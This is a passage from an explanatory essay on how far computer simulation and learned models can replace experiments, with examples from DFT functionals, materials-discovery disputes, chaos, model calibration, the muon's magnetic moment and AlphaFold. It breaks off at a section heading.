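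*Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) describes the exchange-correlation term as the "principal uncontrolled approximation" in practical DFT. "Uncontrolled" means that users have no systematic way to reduce the error and cannot tell from the calculation how large it is. Chemists choose from hundreds of formulas for this term, called functionals. The simplest, the local density approximation (LDA), treats every point as if it lay in a uniform gas of electrons. Hybrid functionals add a term that depends on the individual electron states and takes more computation.

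*Coupled cluster* theory builds up the wavefunction in stages. It starts from a rough solution in which each electron responds only to the average of the others, then adds corrections for one, two or more electrons changing state at once. The standard version, CCSD(T), usually gets the energies of ordinary small molecules right to within chemical accuracy, about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). Chemists can check the result by adding the next correction and seeing how much the answer changes. But the computing time grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the time by 128. The method also becomes unreliable for *strongly correlated* systems, in which several arrangements of the electrons matter equally, including many compounds of metals such as iron and copper.

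Physicists who study solids often use the *GW* method to calculate the energy needed to add or remove an electron. $G$ describes how an electron moves through the material, and $W$ is its repulsion from other electrons, weakened because those electrons shift out of its way.

### The band gap

The *band gap* of a solid is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, so engineers want to calculate it for materials that nobody has made.

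LDA often gives half the true gap or less. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev showed that a thorough version of GW does far better, but it still missed the measured gap by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Most of the error for diamond probably comes from holding the atoms still in the calculation, rather than from the treatment of the electrons. Real atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, which lowers diamond's gap by about 6%. No current method can guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary material.

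GW also requires a lot of computation. The computing time for LDA grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and for standard GW as the fourth power. The table is based on assumed times of one minute for LDA and 100 minutes for GW, both for 100 electrons on a large computer.

| Electrons | LDA (cubic) | GW (fourth power) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
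| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A very capable AI system might find better approximations, as people have. In 2016 physicists published a version of GW whose computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. If it also took 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take 69 days for 1,000 electrons instead of 1.9 years.

An efficient way to calculate the exact functional for every possible system of electrons is very unlikely to exist. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that such a method could also be used to efficiently solve a class of problems that computer scientists think are too hard even for quantum computers. Their proof concerns the hardest cases, which include electrons in specially arranged magnetic fields. Real materials may be much easier, though nobody knows by how much, so the proof gives no reason to think that today's functionals are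 close to the best possible.

### What a small error does to a prediction

An error of a few kcal/mol sounds small, since breaking a typical carbon–carbon bond takes about 85. But the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the height $\Delta G$ of the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross:

$$k\propto e^{-\Delta G/RT}$$

At room temperature, $RT$ (the gas constant times the temperature) is about 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted rate by a factor of $e^{1/0.593}$, or about 5. An error of 3 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of about 160, so a reaction that takes an hour might appear to take 23 seconds or almost a week.

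Small errors in band gaps matter just as much. A semiconductor with a gap of 2.3 electronvolts (eV) emits green light, but a calculation with an error of 0.43 eV, typical of a good hybrid functional, could predict red or blue.

Comparisons between calculated values are often more reliable than the values themselves. If a functional overestimates the barriers of two similar reactions by similar amounts, the errors mostly cancel, and the calculation may correctly predict which reaction is faster. The errors cancel less reliably when the reactions are very different, as they often are in a search for something new.

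### Has machine learning improved accuracy or only speed?

Microsoft's Skala improves the accuracy of DFT by using a neural network to supply the exchange-correlation term while keeping the known parts of the theory (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). The current version was trained on about 400,000 energy differences. On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems, its weighted average error is 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best widely used hybrid functional in the comparison and 6.38 for B3LYP, a popular older hybrid. Hybrids also take three to six times as long as Skala to evaluate the exchange-correlation term.

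Skala predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol, which is within chemical accuracy, on the 183 of 200 test molecules that coupled cluster handles well. Luise and colleagues had removed the test molecules with more than two atoms from the training data.

Skala's training energies came mostly from coupled cluster calculations on small molecules, so this improvement did not depend on new laboratory measurements. Chemists trust those calculations partly because they agreed with past experiments. As Skala's results show, more computation can make a simulation more accurate when a reliable but computationally demanding method can supply the training data. Luise and colleagues name strongly correlated systems as a major remaining obstacle, because nobody can yet produce accurate training energies for them in large numbers.

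Skala also works better on solids than one might expect, given that its training data included only molecules and atoms. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) calculated the band gaps of 15 materials.

| Functional | Average band-gap error, 15 materials |
|---|---|
| LDA | 1.41 eV |
| PBE, a standard functional for solids | 1.18 eV |
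| HSE, a hybrid | 0.435 eV |
| Skala | 0.432 eV |

The difference between Skala and HSE is not meaningful, because their ranking reverses with a different published measurement for boron arsenide. Skala was also very accurate for 13 forms of ice, with an average error of about 0.3 kcal/mol relative to a more computationally demanding simulation method. But it underestimated the spacing between atoms in all ten crystals that Pototschnig and colleagues tested, by 1% to 2% on average. The consistent direction of the error suggests a bias, which they think may be partly due to the lack of solids in the training data.

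Most other recent progress has been in speed. A *learned potential* is a model, fitted to earlier calculations, that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their positions, without solving for the electrons. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) released more than 140 million DFT calculations for training such potentials. The main part of this dataset took at least 6 billion processor-hours, according to *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025), or about 680,000 years on a single processor.

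The resulting potentials reproduce DFT closely. *DPA4* (2026) reports an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol on molecules with compositions unlike those in its training data. Skala has the same average error on small molecules, but its error is measured against a highly accurate reference, while DPA4's is measured against the DFT calculation it reproduces. If that calculation is wrong by 3 kcal/mol, a potential that reproduces it perfectly is also wrong by 3 kcal/mol. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) compares two potentials trained on OMol25 with coupled cluster results and finds average errors of about 2 to 12 kcal/mol, depending on the type of problem. The functional behind OMol25 makes molecules attract each other too strongly, and *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that a potential trained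 on the dataset inherits this bias.

Speed is still useful because it allows larger and longer simulations, and some behaviour appears only in those. It also lets chemists reserve accurate methods for the steps that need them. In *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a potential trained on OMol25 helped find the top of the energy barrier in 28 of 29 test reactions, with an average of fewer than four slow force calculations per successful search.

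Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*, give two small examples of a learned potential that is more accurate than the methods that produced its training data, which many chemists believe is impossible. For ammonia, they trained one potential on several methods of increasing accuracy, then used a standard formula to extrapolate from the sequence. The average error was 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the best method in the training data. The extra accuracy came from the formula, which chemists already used, but the potential made it possible to apply the formula millions of times with little computation.

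The second counterexample is weaker. Dral and colleagues reduced the error in the energy barrier for a hydrogen atom moving within malonaldehyde from 1.23 to 0.05 kcal/mol. But they adjusted one setting until the potential matched a coupled cluster calculation of that same barrier, so the close agreement is not surprising. Both molecules have fewer than ten atoms, and no one has shown a comparable gain across chemistry.

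### Screening a million candidates

Even an inaccurate simulation can be useful for deciding what to test in a laboratory. Suppose that one material in 10,000 has some desired property, and that a simulated test passes 90% of the good materials and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. Out of a million candidates, 100 are good and 90 of those pass. Of the 999,900 bad ones, 49,995 pass. The share of passed materials that are good is

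$$\frac{90}{90+49{,}995}\approx0.18\%$$

A material that passes the test is 18 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory as an untested one, which could save years of work. But more than 99.8% of the materials that pass are bad, so a pass is not a reliable conclusion. For half of them to be good, the test could wrongly pass only about one bad material in 11,000.

A second test with the same error rates would raise the share to about 3% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But two DFT calculations with similar functionals tend to make the same mistakes, so the second might remove very few of the bad materials that the first missed. Luise and colleagues say that real screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

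The best-known dispute over such a search concerns GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind. In November 2023 its developers reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were stable. A neural network proposed structures, DFT calculated their energies, and the developers retrained the network on the results. "Stable" meant that the calculated energy was lower than that of any known combination of competing compounds. Laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that the method can find real crystals. But chemists do not choose what to make at random, so these 736 do not show how many of the others are real.

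In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. The calculated energies may still be correct, but a compound needs much more than a low calculated energy to be a useful new material.

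On the same day, researchers at Berkeley reported that their A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that chose and carried out its own recipes, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the robot had probably made a known compound with two metals mixed at random over the same positions, rather than the new compound the simulations had predicted, with each metal in its own position. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

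The mistake is easy to understand from the physics. The DFT calculations described perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but heat favours disorder. If two metals in equal numbers mix at random over a set of positions, the free energy per mole of positions falls by

$$RT\ln2$$

At 1,000 °C, a typical temperature for making such compounds, this is about 1.75 kcal/mol, which can be enough to make the mixed crystal more stable than the ordered one. A simulation that included disorder could have predicted this, but it would have needed more computation.

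### When the sample is not what the simulation assumes

In July 2023 a team in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a lead compound containing some copper, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. About a week later Sinéad Griffin, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, posted DFT calculations showing *flat bands* in LK-99. In a flat band, many electrons have nearly the same energy. Physicists have seen flat bands in several superconductors, but they also occur in many materials that don't superconduct. Many people online took her results as confirmation, although Griffin said she had not shown LK-99 to be a superconductor. Her calculation assumed a pure crystal with copper atoms in one particular position, and later calculations found copper would be more stable elsewhere.

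The explanation was copper sulfide, an impurity that the Korean team's recipe also produced and that the simulation did not include. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, noticed that the sample's electrical resistance dropped sharply at about 104 °C. He recognised this as the temperature at which copper sulfide changes its structure, which chemists had known for decades. A team in Beijing then measured a similar drop in copper sulfide itself, and a group in Stuttgart grew LK-99 crystals without the impurity and found that they were insulators.

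Jain's idea came from the published record and a graph in the team's own paper, so it is a good example of what can be learned from existing data. No simulation of pure LK-99, however accurate, could have suggested it. The explanation was already very plausible, and the new measurements made it reliable.

Impurities affect some properties far more than others. If one atom in a million in a block of silicon is phosphorus, the block's density hardly changes, but at room temperature the block conducts electricity more than a million times as well as pure silicon. Someone who could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly, but did not know about the phosphorus, would calculate the conductivity of pure silicon instead. The supplier's records might list the phosphorus, but if they don't, somebody has to measure the block.

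### Chaos

In a *chaotic* system, even a tiny error in the starting conditions eventually ruins a prediction, because errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is $\delta_0$ and it grows at a rate $\lambda$, then after a time $t$ it is $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable limit $\Delta$, which happens at

$$t_{\max}=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

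Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or about $6.9/\lambda$, to this time. Another thousandfold improvement adds only the same amount again.

The Solar System is chaotic, but errors in predicting its motion grow slowly. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. Measurements a thousand times better would extend predictions by about 30 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows in 100 million years to about 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun.

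Weather becomes unpredictable much sooner. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say that after about 10 days, simulations predict the weather at a given place less accurately than historical averages do. Small disturbances, such as those inside a single cloud, grow much faster than large ones, so making the starting data a thousand times as accurate would add less than the roughly 20 days expected if errors always doubled every two days. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that starting data ten times as accurate would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, and that further improvements would add less. A learned weather model may run much faster than a conventional simulation, but it also needs starting data.

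Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos therefore limits what even an AI system of unlimited intelligence could predict. Better reasoning can remove errors in the calculation, but it cannot supply missing measurements, and quantum mechanics limits how precise any measurement can be. Their argument is sound for the exact future of a chaotic system. They accept that its statistics are often predictable, so a simulation can describe a city's July climate without predicting the weather on any particular day. In some systems, the statistics also change unpredictably.

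In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years of the Solar System, with starting positions for Mercury that differed by less than a metre. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or fall into the Sun. Astronomers can therefore estimate the chance of such a collision, but they cannot calculate whether it will happen.

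## How far can a simulation be trusted where it has not been tested?

Laskar and Gastineau's 1% figure for Mercury came from 2,501 runs, so chance alone could shift it by about 0.2 percentage points. A million runs would reduce that to about 0.01 points, but the figure would still describe only the simulated Solar System. If the equations leave out something that matters to Mercury, more runs would not correct the error, because every run uses the same equations.

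For an average over $n$ independent runs, the *mean squared error*, the expected squared distance from the true value, has two parts:

$$\text{MSE}=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single runs, and $b$ is the *bias*, the difference between the average of infinitely many runs and the true value. If the bias is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 1, the typical error (the square root of the MSE) is 0.316 after 100 runs and 0.300 after a million. Someone who sees only the output can calculate the scatter but not the bias, so they would estimate the error as 0.1 after 100 runs and 0.001 after a million, and the second estimate is only 1/300 of the typical error.

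### The simple machine

Modellers who have some real measurements usually *calibrate* the simulation, which means choosing the parameter values that fit the measurements best. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan argued that the model discrepancy, which remains even with the best values, should have its own term. In a simplified form, their equation for a measurement $y_i$ taken under conditions $x_i$ is

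$$y_i=f(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $f$ is the simulation's prediction with parameters $\theta$, $\delta$ is the model discrepancy and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error.

In 2014 Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan used an invented machine to show what happens when a modeller leaves out $\delta$. Without friction, the machine would deliver 0.65 units of work per unit of effort. Friction takes a larger share of the work as effort increases, so the machine delivers $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$ for an effort $x$. The modeller ignores friction and fits a straight line, $\theta x$, hoping that $\theta$ will match the frictionless efficiency of 0.65.

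*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) uses the same machine with 31 measurements. If these are evenly spaced between efforts of 0.2 and 4, and each has a random error of 0.01, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.565, with a calculated error of about 0.0008. The true efficiency differs from this slope by more than 100 times that error. Repeating every measurement 100 times leaves the slope about the same but cuts the calculated error to 0.00008, so the extra data only make the modeller more confident in the wrong value. The line is also less accurate outside the tested range, going from 4% too high at an effort of 4 to 30% too high at an effort of 10.

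A careful modeller could notice the problem, because the machine delivers more than the line predicts at efforts below about 3 and less at higher efforts. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration follow a smooth pattern like this one.

But adding the term does not determine the efficiency. For any value of $\theta$, some function $\delta(x)$ makes up the difference exactly, so the measurements alone cannot separate $\theta$ from $\delta$. This is a structural non-identifiability, like that of the radioactive sample and its detector, and the estimate of $\theta$ depends on the prior for $\delta$. *Physical Parameter Calibration* reports that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method works well on the machine when the prior includes strong assumptions about the slope of the discrepancy, but that such assumptions are hard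 to obtain. An engineer who knows that friction hardly matters at low effort could supply one. For example, at an effort of 0.2 the machine delivers 0.644 units per unit of effort, close to the true efficiency.

The same problem occurs in models of blood flow. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simplified model of the arteries to data from a more detailed one. Without a discrepancy term, its estimates of the arteries' resistance and elasticity were biased and overconfident. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that with a discrepancy term, the estimated ranges included the true values for every simulated person, though some ranges were very wide. Sharing information across people about the discrepancy narrowed the ranges by about a third for resistance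 and almost half for elasticity.

### Simulation-based inference

Many simulators are so complicated that nobody can write down the likelihood of the data for given parameters. *Simulation-based inference* does not need a formula for it. The modeller draws many sets of parameter values from the prior and runs the simulator with each set. A neural network learns from these examples which parameter values tend to produce which outputs. Given the real observation, the network then returns a posterior for the parameters.

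The network is trained only on examples from the simulator, so its posterior can be wrong even if training goes perfectly, as *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) explains. Statisticians call a simulator *misspecified* if no parameter values make it reproduce the real process exactly. Realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree, as *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) acknowledges, so the important question is whether the mismatch changes the conclusion.

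A practical guide, *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), describes two checks a modeller can make before training the network. The quicker one is to plot the simulated outputs and see whether the real observation falls among them. This can miss some mismatches, such as an unusual combination of individually normal values. The more thorough check uses a separate model to estimate how probable the real observation and the simulated outputs are under the simulator. If the real observation is far less probable than all the simulated outputs, the simulator is probably wrong.

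Neither check can detect an error that leaves the data looking normal. Suppose a simulator of the radioactive sample is set up with a detector that catches 20% of decays, but the real detector catches 40%. The real counts will pass both checks, and the estimated activity will be twice the true value.

*Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) presents a test for misspecification and confidence intervals that remain valid when the simulator is wrong. However, the intervals are for the parameter value that brings the simulator closest to reality. For the simple machine, that value is about 0.565 when closeness is measured by squared error. It is useful for predicting the machine's output within the tested range, but it is not the machine's efficiency.

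Other methods try to recover the true parameters. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* assumes that something the simulator omits has corrupted the real data without changing what the parameters mean. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) trains a network on many simulations, then uses a small set of real cases to correct its posteriors. These methods can help a lot, but each needs either an assumption about the simulator's error or real measurements that reveal it.

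### Correcting many simulations with a few measurements

When the aim is an average over many cases, a few real measurements can remove the bias without any theory of where it came from. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, which they called *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose a chemist wants the average yield of a reaction across a large collection of catalysts. She simulates $N$ of them, measures $n$ others in the laboratory and simulates those $n$ too. Her estimate is

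$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The first sum is the average simulated yield. The second is the average difference between measured and simulated yields, so it corrects the bias. If the simulation overestimates every yield by 30 percentage points, the correction removes all 30. The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

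With unlimited simulations the first term disappears. Measurements alone would give a variance of $\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$, so the number of experiments needed for the same precision falls to the fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

A simulation can reduce the number of experiments needed for a given precision to the share of the variance it leaves unexplained, so one that explains 75% of the variance cuts the number to a quarter. For example, if catalyst yields have a standard deviation of 10 points, measuring 400 catalysts gives the average yield with a standard error of 0.5 points. With the simulation, 100 measurements give the same error if the number of simulated catalysts is unlimited. With 10,000 simulated catalysts, the error rises only to 0.507 points.

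Cutting the number of experiments to a hundredth would require a simulation that explains 99% of the variance, and with no experiments, the simulation's errors cannot be corrected. A poor simulation can make the estimate worse than one based on measurements alone. A later version of the method reduces this risk by giving the simulation less weight when it predicts the measurements badly.

The method assumes that the measured cases represent the cases of interest, as a random sample would. Suppose the chemist measures only the 100 cheapest catalysts. The simulation is 2 points too high on average for these, but 8 points too high across the whole collection. Her corrected average is then 6 points too high, yet its calculated error is still about 0.5. Models learned from data can fail for a similar reason, known as distribution shift.

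The real measurements can come from an archive, and then the correction needs no new experiment. But researchers rarely choose what to measure at random. The GNoME crystals that chemists had already made, for example, were not a random sample. If the archive records why researchers chose each case, an analyst may be able to reweight the data to compensate, except for kinds of cases that nobody measured. The correction also applies only to the average, so the chemist can't use it to identify the best catalyst.

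### Relying on a system without a full test

*Validation* means comparing a simulation with measurements of the real system. Weather forecasters can validate their simulations every day. Validating simulations of nuclear weapons is much harder for the United States, because it held the last of its more than 1,000 nuclear explosive tests in September 1992.

The US nuclear stockpile stewardship programme, which began in the 1990s, combines several kinds of evidence. Technicians inspect samples from the stockpile for defects and signs of ageing. Scientists run laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, use the results to improve simulations, and check whether the simulations reproduce records of past tests. Every year the directors of three national laboratories assess whether the stockpile remains safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume explosive testing.

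The laboratories compare the *margin* $M$, the amount by which expected performance exceeds the minimum required, with the uncertainty $U$. If engineers expect a bridge to hold 100 tonnes and it needs to hold 60, the margin is 40 tonnes. An uncertainty of 15 tonnes gives a ratio $M/U$ of about 2.7, which is reassuring. An uncertainty of 50 tonnes gives 0.8, so the bridge might not hold the required load. Even a rough simulation can therefore support a reliable conclusion if the margin is large. But $U$ has to include model discrepancy, and past tests are most informative about the discrepancy under conditions similar to those tests.

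This is a strong example of assurance without a full test, partly because the question is narrow. The laboratories mostly need to know whether designs that worked in past tests still work as they age. The same evidence would give much weaker support to a very different design. Two of the laboratories review each other's work using separate simulation codes, but both rely on the same historical tests, so their reviews are only partly independent. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot check it.

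The programme has built some of the world's largest experimental facilities, so it does not show that simulation can replace experiments. One of them, the National Ignition Facility in California, fires lasers at small capsules of fusion fuel. Simulations had suggested that by 2012 the fuel could release more energy than the lasers delivered. The early experiments fell far short, and the facility reached that goal only in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and design changes. By then its scientists had learned to correct their simulations with data from earlier shots. Brian Spears and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model combining the two had put the chance of success above 70% before the successful experiment. One success cannot show that this estimate was accurate, but it is encouraging for the approach of continually correcting simulations with experiments.

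### The muon's magnetism

Simulation has recently given particle physicists reason to doubt some existing measurements. The *muon*, a short-lived and heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet, and the number $g$ describes its strength. Without quantum effects, $g$ would be exactly 2, and physicists study the small excess, $a=(g-2)/2$. Unknown particles could change $a$, so a difference between its measured and predicted values might reveal them.

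At Fermilab, physicists sent muons around a magnetic ring and measured how much faster the direction of their magnetism turned than their direction of travel. This difference is proportional to $a$. Five groups analysed the data with secret offsets added, so that nobody could steer the result towards an expected answer. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports the final result, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Combining it with earlier experiments gives $a$ as $116{,}592{,}071.5\pm14.5$ in units of $10^{-11}$, which the figures below also use.

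The hardest part of the prediction is *hadronic vacuum polarisation*, an effect of *hadrons*, particles made of quarks, that appear briefly around the muon. Physicists can estimate it from existing experiments in which electrons and positrons collide and produce hadrons, because the underlying process is the same. The formula is

$$a_{\text{had}}=\left(\frac{\alpha m_\mu}{3\pi}\right)^2\int\frac{\hat K(s)}{s^2}\,R(s)\,ds$$

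Here $\alpha$ is the strength of electromagnetism, $m_\mu$ is the muon's mass, $s$ is the square of the collision energy, and $\hat K$ is a known function. Experiments measure $R(s)$, which describes how often the collisions produce hadrons. The factor $1/s^2$ gives most of the weight to low energies, where the collisions most often produce a pair of particles called pions. These pairs account for about 73% of the total.

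In 2020 an international group of theorists estimated the hadronic effect at $6{,}931\pm40$ from collision data. *Review of hadronic vacuum polarization calculations via $e^+e^-$ measurements* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the resulting prediction for $a$ differs from the measured value by more than five standard deviations, which could have been a first sign of new physics. But in 2023 the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk reported more pion pairs than earlier experiments had found. Zhang compares the contribution of pion pairs at energies from 0.6 to 0.88 gigaelectronvolts, as calculated from each experiment's data.

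| Experiment | Contribution to $a$, in units of $10^{-11}$ |
|---|---|
| KLOE | 3,606 ± 21 |
| BESIII | 3,618 ± 36 |
| SND (2020) | 3,667 ± 32 |
| BABAR (2009) | 3,701 ± 27 |
| CMD-3 | 3,793 ± 30 |

KLOE and CMD-3 differ by 187, about five times their combined uncertainty. They cannot both be right, and averaging them would produce a precise number with little meaning. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in the theorists' white paper *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, found no scientific grounds for discarding any of the datasets and did not give an estimate based on them.

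They used *lattice* calculations instead. These simulate the strong force, which binds quarks together, on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists repeat the calculation with finer grids and extrapolate to a spacing of zero, so they can estimate and reduce the error the grid introduces, unlike the exchange-correlation error in chemistry. The calculations still need a few measured quantities, such as particle masses, but not the disputed collision data.

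In 2021 one such calculation had already brought the prediction much closer to experiment. The 2025 white paper drew on 17 papers from eight independent collaborations and put the hadronic effect at $7{,}132\pm61$. This was 201 higher than the 2020 estimate, or five times the uncertainty given then. The new prediction for $a$ is $116{,}592{,}033\pm62$, which is $38\pm63$ below the measured value, so the apparent evidence for unknown particles has disappeared. Small effects of unknown particles remain possible. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) point out in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* that the prediction is still about four times as uncertain as the measurement.

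A Jülich press release, *Verhalten im Einklang mit Standardmodell* (2026), describes a more precise prediction that agrees with experiment to within half a standard deviation. The prediction combines lattice calculations with selected collision data, so it is not fully independent of the older experiments.

Nobody has yet explained why the collision experiments disagree. According to Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026), the older calculations still seem valid, so something may have gone wrong in the experiments behind them. The conflict also appears in a smaller correction to $a$. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) find a difference of 4.6 standard deviations between their lattice result and estimates from collision data that exclude CMD-3.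 Both corrections depend on the same hadronic effect, so this discrepancy is part of the same problem.

One possible cause of the low results from KLOE and BESIII is a simulation used in the measurements themselves. KLOE, BESIII and BABAR all use collisions in which an electron or positron first loses energy by emitting a photon, and physicists simulate this radiation to interpret the results. BABAR's scientists found that a standard program, Phokhara, predicts about 25% too many events with a certain kind of extra photon. It also leaves out events with three energetic photons, which make up about 3.5% of the data. Zhang, a member of the BABAR team, says that the 2009 BABAR result is unaffected but that experiments relying heavily on Phokhara may be affected. Nobody has shown that Phokhara's errors account for the low results.

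*A New Precise Measurement of the $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-(\gamma)$ Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) uses archived data from BABAR, which stopped collecting data in 2008. The team analysed the full dataset, about twice as much as in 2009, and used a different way of telling pions from muons. They validated the method by counting pairs of muons, whose rate theory predicts very accurately. The count was 0.992 times the prediction, with an uncertainty of about 0.007. They looked at the pion result only after doing a version of this check with the final scale hidden.

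The new result is about 2% higher than BABAR's old one at the energies that matter most. It agrees with CMD-3 and with recent lattice calculations, but differs from KLOE by 4.2 standard deviations and from BESIII by 3.0. This is good evidence for the lattice prediction, and it required no new collisions. Hertzog and Hoferichter report that KLOE also has a large amount of unanalysed data, which its scientists are now studying. Reanalysis may explain KLOE's low result, but it could fail if the cause is something the detector did not record. A planned experiment, MUonE, would avoid the disputed measurements by scattering muons off electrons to measure the hadronic effect.

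## Can models learned from data stand in for missing equations?

Physicists calculating the muon's magnetism know which equations to solve, but for many other systems nobody can solve the equations or even write them down. A *learned model* is a predictor fitted to data without governing equations. It takes a description of a case, such as a protein's sequence, and returns an answer, such as the protein's shape. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the recorded ones. This requires many recorded cases that have reliable answers and resemble the cases people will later ask about.

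Developers usually test a learned model on *held-out* cases, which they randomly set aside before training. The result estimates the model's average error on cases like those in the training data. It may say little about other cases, and the difference between the two is called *distribution shift*. If $L$ is the error on a case $x$, and $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ describe how common such cases are in the old and new conditions, the average error in the new conditions is

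$$\mathbb E_q[L]=\mathbb E_p\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L\right]$$

A developer can use this formula to reweight the held-out errors, but only if every kind of new case also occurs among the old ones and the relation between cases and answers stays the same.

A learned model can be accurate within the range of its data and badly wrong outside it. The simple machine with friction, which delivers $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$ units of work for an effort $x$, is an example. Suppose a learned model fits the curve $0.648x-0.027x^2$ to measurements at efforts from 0.2 to 4. In that range the curve is never wrong by more than 0.007, which is less than the random error of a single measurement, so the model would do well on held-out measurements. But at an effort of 20 it predicts 2.16 units of work, while the machine delivers 6.5. An engineer who knew the equation for friction could have calculated the correct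 value.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Simulating the folding atom by atom takes enormous computation. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the final shape without simulating the folding.

AlphaFold 2 learned from two kinds of existing data. The first was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, which by 2020 held about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined by X-rays and other methods. The second was the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is more likely to survive when the other changes to match, so positions that change together across species are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on these patterns, and its accuracy drops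 substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

The best evidence for AlphaFold 2's accuracy came from CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström (a tenth of a nanometre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

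AlphaFold 2 is the strongest case of a learned model replacing a calculation that nobody could do. It estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, and biologists can often, but not always, rely on the parts it rates highly. In 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with X-ray data and found that most of the highly rated parts matched closely, but some were distorted or had whole sections at the wrong angle. They recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses.

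### Motion, mutations and binding

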